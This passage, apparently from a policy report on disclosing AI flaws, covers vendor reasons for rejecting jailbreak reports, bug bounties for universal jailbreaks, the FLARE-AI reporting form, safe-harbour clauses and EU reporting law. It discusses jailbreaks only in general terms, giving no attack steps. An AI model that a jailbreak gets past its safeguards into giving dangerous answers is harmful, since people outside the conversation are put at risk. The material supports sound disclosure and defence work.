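Piao and colleagues also took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, and linked 320 of them to companies in the sample (319 in the paper's results section). Discrimination and toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%) together made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies treat such problems as reportable flaws. Security attacks and lack of robustness together accounted for 29%, and privacy for 11%.

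This mismatch doesn't show that the policies have the wrong scope, because incident records overrepresent problems that the public can see. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of the companies named in the incidents, so the mix of problems also depends on which products the press follows. Even if misinformation is common, a bug bounty may be a poor way to deal with it. The paper therefore recommends only that vendors track safety problems and give people somewhere to report them, whether or not they pay for reports.

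The policies also came later than the problems. Companies added 70% of the mentions of AI in their policies in 2023 and 2024, but only 45% of the incidents and 46% of the academic papers in the comparison date from those years. Some companies may have accepted reports of AI flaws under their general rules before their policies mentioned AI.

### Whether vendors should accept jailbreaks

Vendors give several reasons for rejecting reports of AI flaws. Eight companies in the study exclude issues without enough demonstrated impact, and seven exclude what they regard as expected model behaviour. Five object that the results don't reliably repeat, four accept the risk as low, and two say they can't patch the problem. Google argues in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI says such issues are "not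 standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

The argument that a flaw affects only the user's own session is good for a shop's assistant without tools, since a customer who gets it to swear has little effect on anyone else. The argument is much weaker when the answer itself is dangerous. If a chatbot explains how to make a toxic chemical, it puts people outside the conversation at risk.

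Lack of repeatability is a poor reason to refuse a report, because the researcher can supply a success rate and the vendor can test it. The claim that jailbreaks can't be patched is a stronger objection. In a bounty program, the vendor pays for a flaw and fixes it so that it won't have to pay for the same flaw again. If a small change in wording produces a new jailbreak, the vendor could keep paying indefinitely without making the model much safer.

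That is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify refusing reports of them. Longpre and colleagues object that many bounties exclude content and misuse problems or redirect them elsewhere, and that developers often confuse people by having two or three addresses for different kinds of report. They link this to a poor reporting culture in which researchers post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. They don't measure how many of those researchers would have used a better channel. Some surely post for the attention, but researchers whose reports are refused have less reason to keep the flaws private.

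Piao and colleagues conclude from the vendors' own statements that the companies are selling products they admit they can't fully fix. They also present the case for the vendors, which is that nobody expects the maker of a spellchecker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. On this view, the expectation that the maker will prevent harm is part of what is new about AI.

Anthropic has found a workable middle position by running a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. These are rarer than one-off tricks and reveal more about the company's defences, so they are a useful way to spend a limited budget. Priceline decides case by case and pays for issues that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". Both approaches require staff who can judge the reports, which a small supplier may not have. Such a company could accept jailbreak reports,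 publish how it handles them, and pay only when a jailbreak lets users access data or perform actions that should be off limits to them.

### FLARE-AI: one report for several recipients

A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models currently has to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, used incompatible categories and differed in what they accepted. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. There was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

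Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that they built after consulting 49 people at 32 organisations. The form accepts any kind of flaw or incident and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers on the reporting form determine which questions come next, so that someone reporting an accidental failure doesn't have to describe an attacker. Answering yes to the third question stops the submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30.

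FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report. The researcher can only download it, or also send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected model. By default, it keeps no copy of the report on its own server. CERT/CC, the non-profit MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the design, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their own systems.

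For chatbots, the form's main advantage is that it has fields for details other forms miss, such as the version and how the researcher reached the model. It also makes it easier to send everyone the same facts. A shop or small plugin maker is unlikely to be on the recipient list, so a researcher would probably have to download the report and email it to them.

Sending a report to more organisations makes a leak more likely, and some incident databases publish what they receive. A researcher with an unfixed flaw should therefore report it first to the companies that can fix it, perhaps through a coordinator, and to the public databases only after the fix. The tool makes it easy to send the report to all of them at once, which would be a mistake while the flaw is unfixed.

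Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. In trials, security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and the team corrected confusing terms and added missing options. These trials provide evidence about how easy the form is to use. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators, so it isn't a way to meet legal reporting duties.

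### Safe harbour and what it leaves out

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In the sample clause in CISA's guide, the company promises that if a researcher makes a good-faith effort to comply with its policy, it will treat the research as authorised, work with the researcher on a fix and "not recommend or pursue legal action". The company also promises to make its authorisation known if somebody else sues over work that followed the policy.

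The word "authorised" does much of the work, because most computer crime laws punish access without permission. The clause still has gaps for anyone testing a chatbot:

- As in a commissioned audit, a shop can authorise tests only of what it controls.
- The sample clause covers legal action, and doesn't stop a company from closing the researcher's account.
- It can't remove the rights of customers whose conversations the researcher has read.
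- It depends on the policy's scope, so if the policy excludes jailbreaks or the chatbot altogether, testing them may fall outside the promise.

In Piao and colleagues' sample of 264 companies, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that didn't. That works out at about 54 companies, or one in five.

Without such a promise, the researcher's legal protection depends on national law. The legal risk is low for someone who types ordinary questions into a public chat box. It rises when the researcher alters requests, uses a guessed password or opens other people's records.

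In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and lets some victims sue. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also prohibits getting round technical locks on copyrighted material, including software, with a limited exemption for security research.

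The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence even if it does no damage. Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research, so researchers depend heavily on the system owner's permission.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make intentional unauthorised access to a computer system a crime, at least in cases that aren't minor. The details differ by country. Belgium, for example, has protected researchers since 2023 if they meet conditions that include promptly reporting the flaw to the national cybersecurity centre. Data protection law can also apply to a researcher who copies personal data from a chatbot.

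More than one country's law may apply when the researcher, the shop and the server are in different countries. Many policies give little help with this. Among policies that don't mention AI, three-quarters of the compliance sections name no particular law, and typically contain only a general instruction to obey all applicable laws.

### Whether the EU's reporting duties cover hosted chatbots

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

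The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that a manufacturer puts on the market. CISA's guide describes it more broadly, as requiring all suppliers operating in the EU to have a disclosure policy. The duty to have a disclosure policy starts in December 2027, later than the reporting duty. A service that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act. A hosted service is covered if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer designed the service or had it designed.

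| Chatbot | Likely position |
| --- | --- |
| A shop's chatbot that runs only on its website | Outside the Act |
| A commercial plugin that shops install on their own servers | The plugin's maker has to report |
| A chatbot built into a phone app or device and dependent on the maker's server | The maker has to report, including for flaws in that server |
| A model that a provider offers only as an online service | Probably outside the Act |

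Most customer-service chatbots are of the first kind, so the new duties will reveal little about them. The Act would probably not cover Eurostar's chatbot, for example, if it ran only on the company's website. The operator may still be subject to other laws, such as the GDPR if attackers take personal data, or the EU's NIS 2 Directive if the company runs an essential service.

Even when the Act applies, a researcher's report doesn't by itself start the 24-hour reporting period. That period starts only once the manufacturer has reliable evidence that somebody malicious has used the flaw, and good-faith testing doesn't count as exploitation. The manufacturer's reports to the authorities aren't automatically public, so its customers and other deployers may not hear of the flaw.
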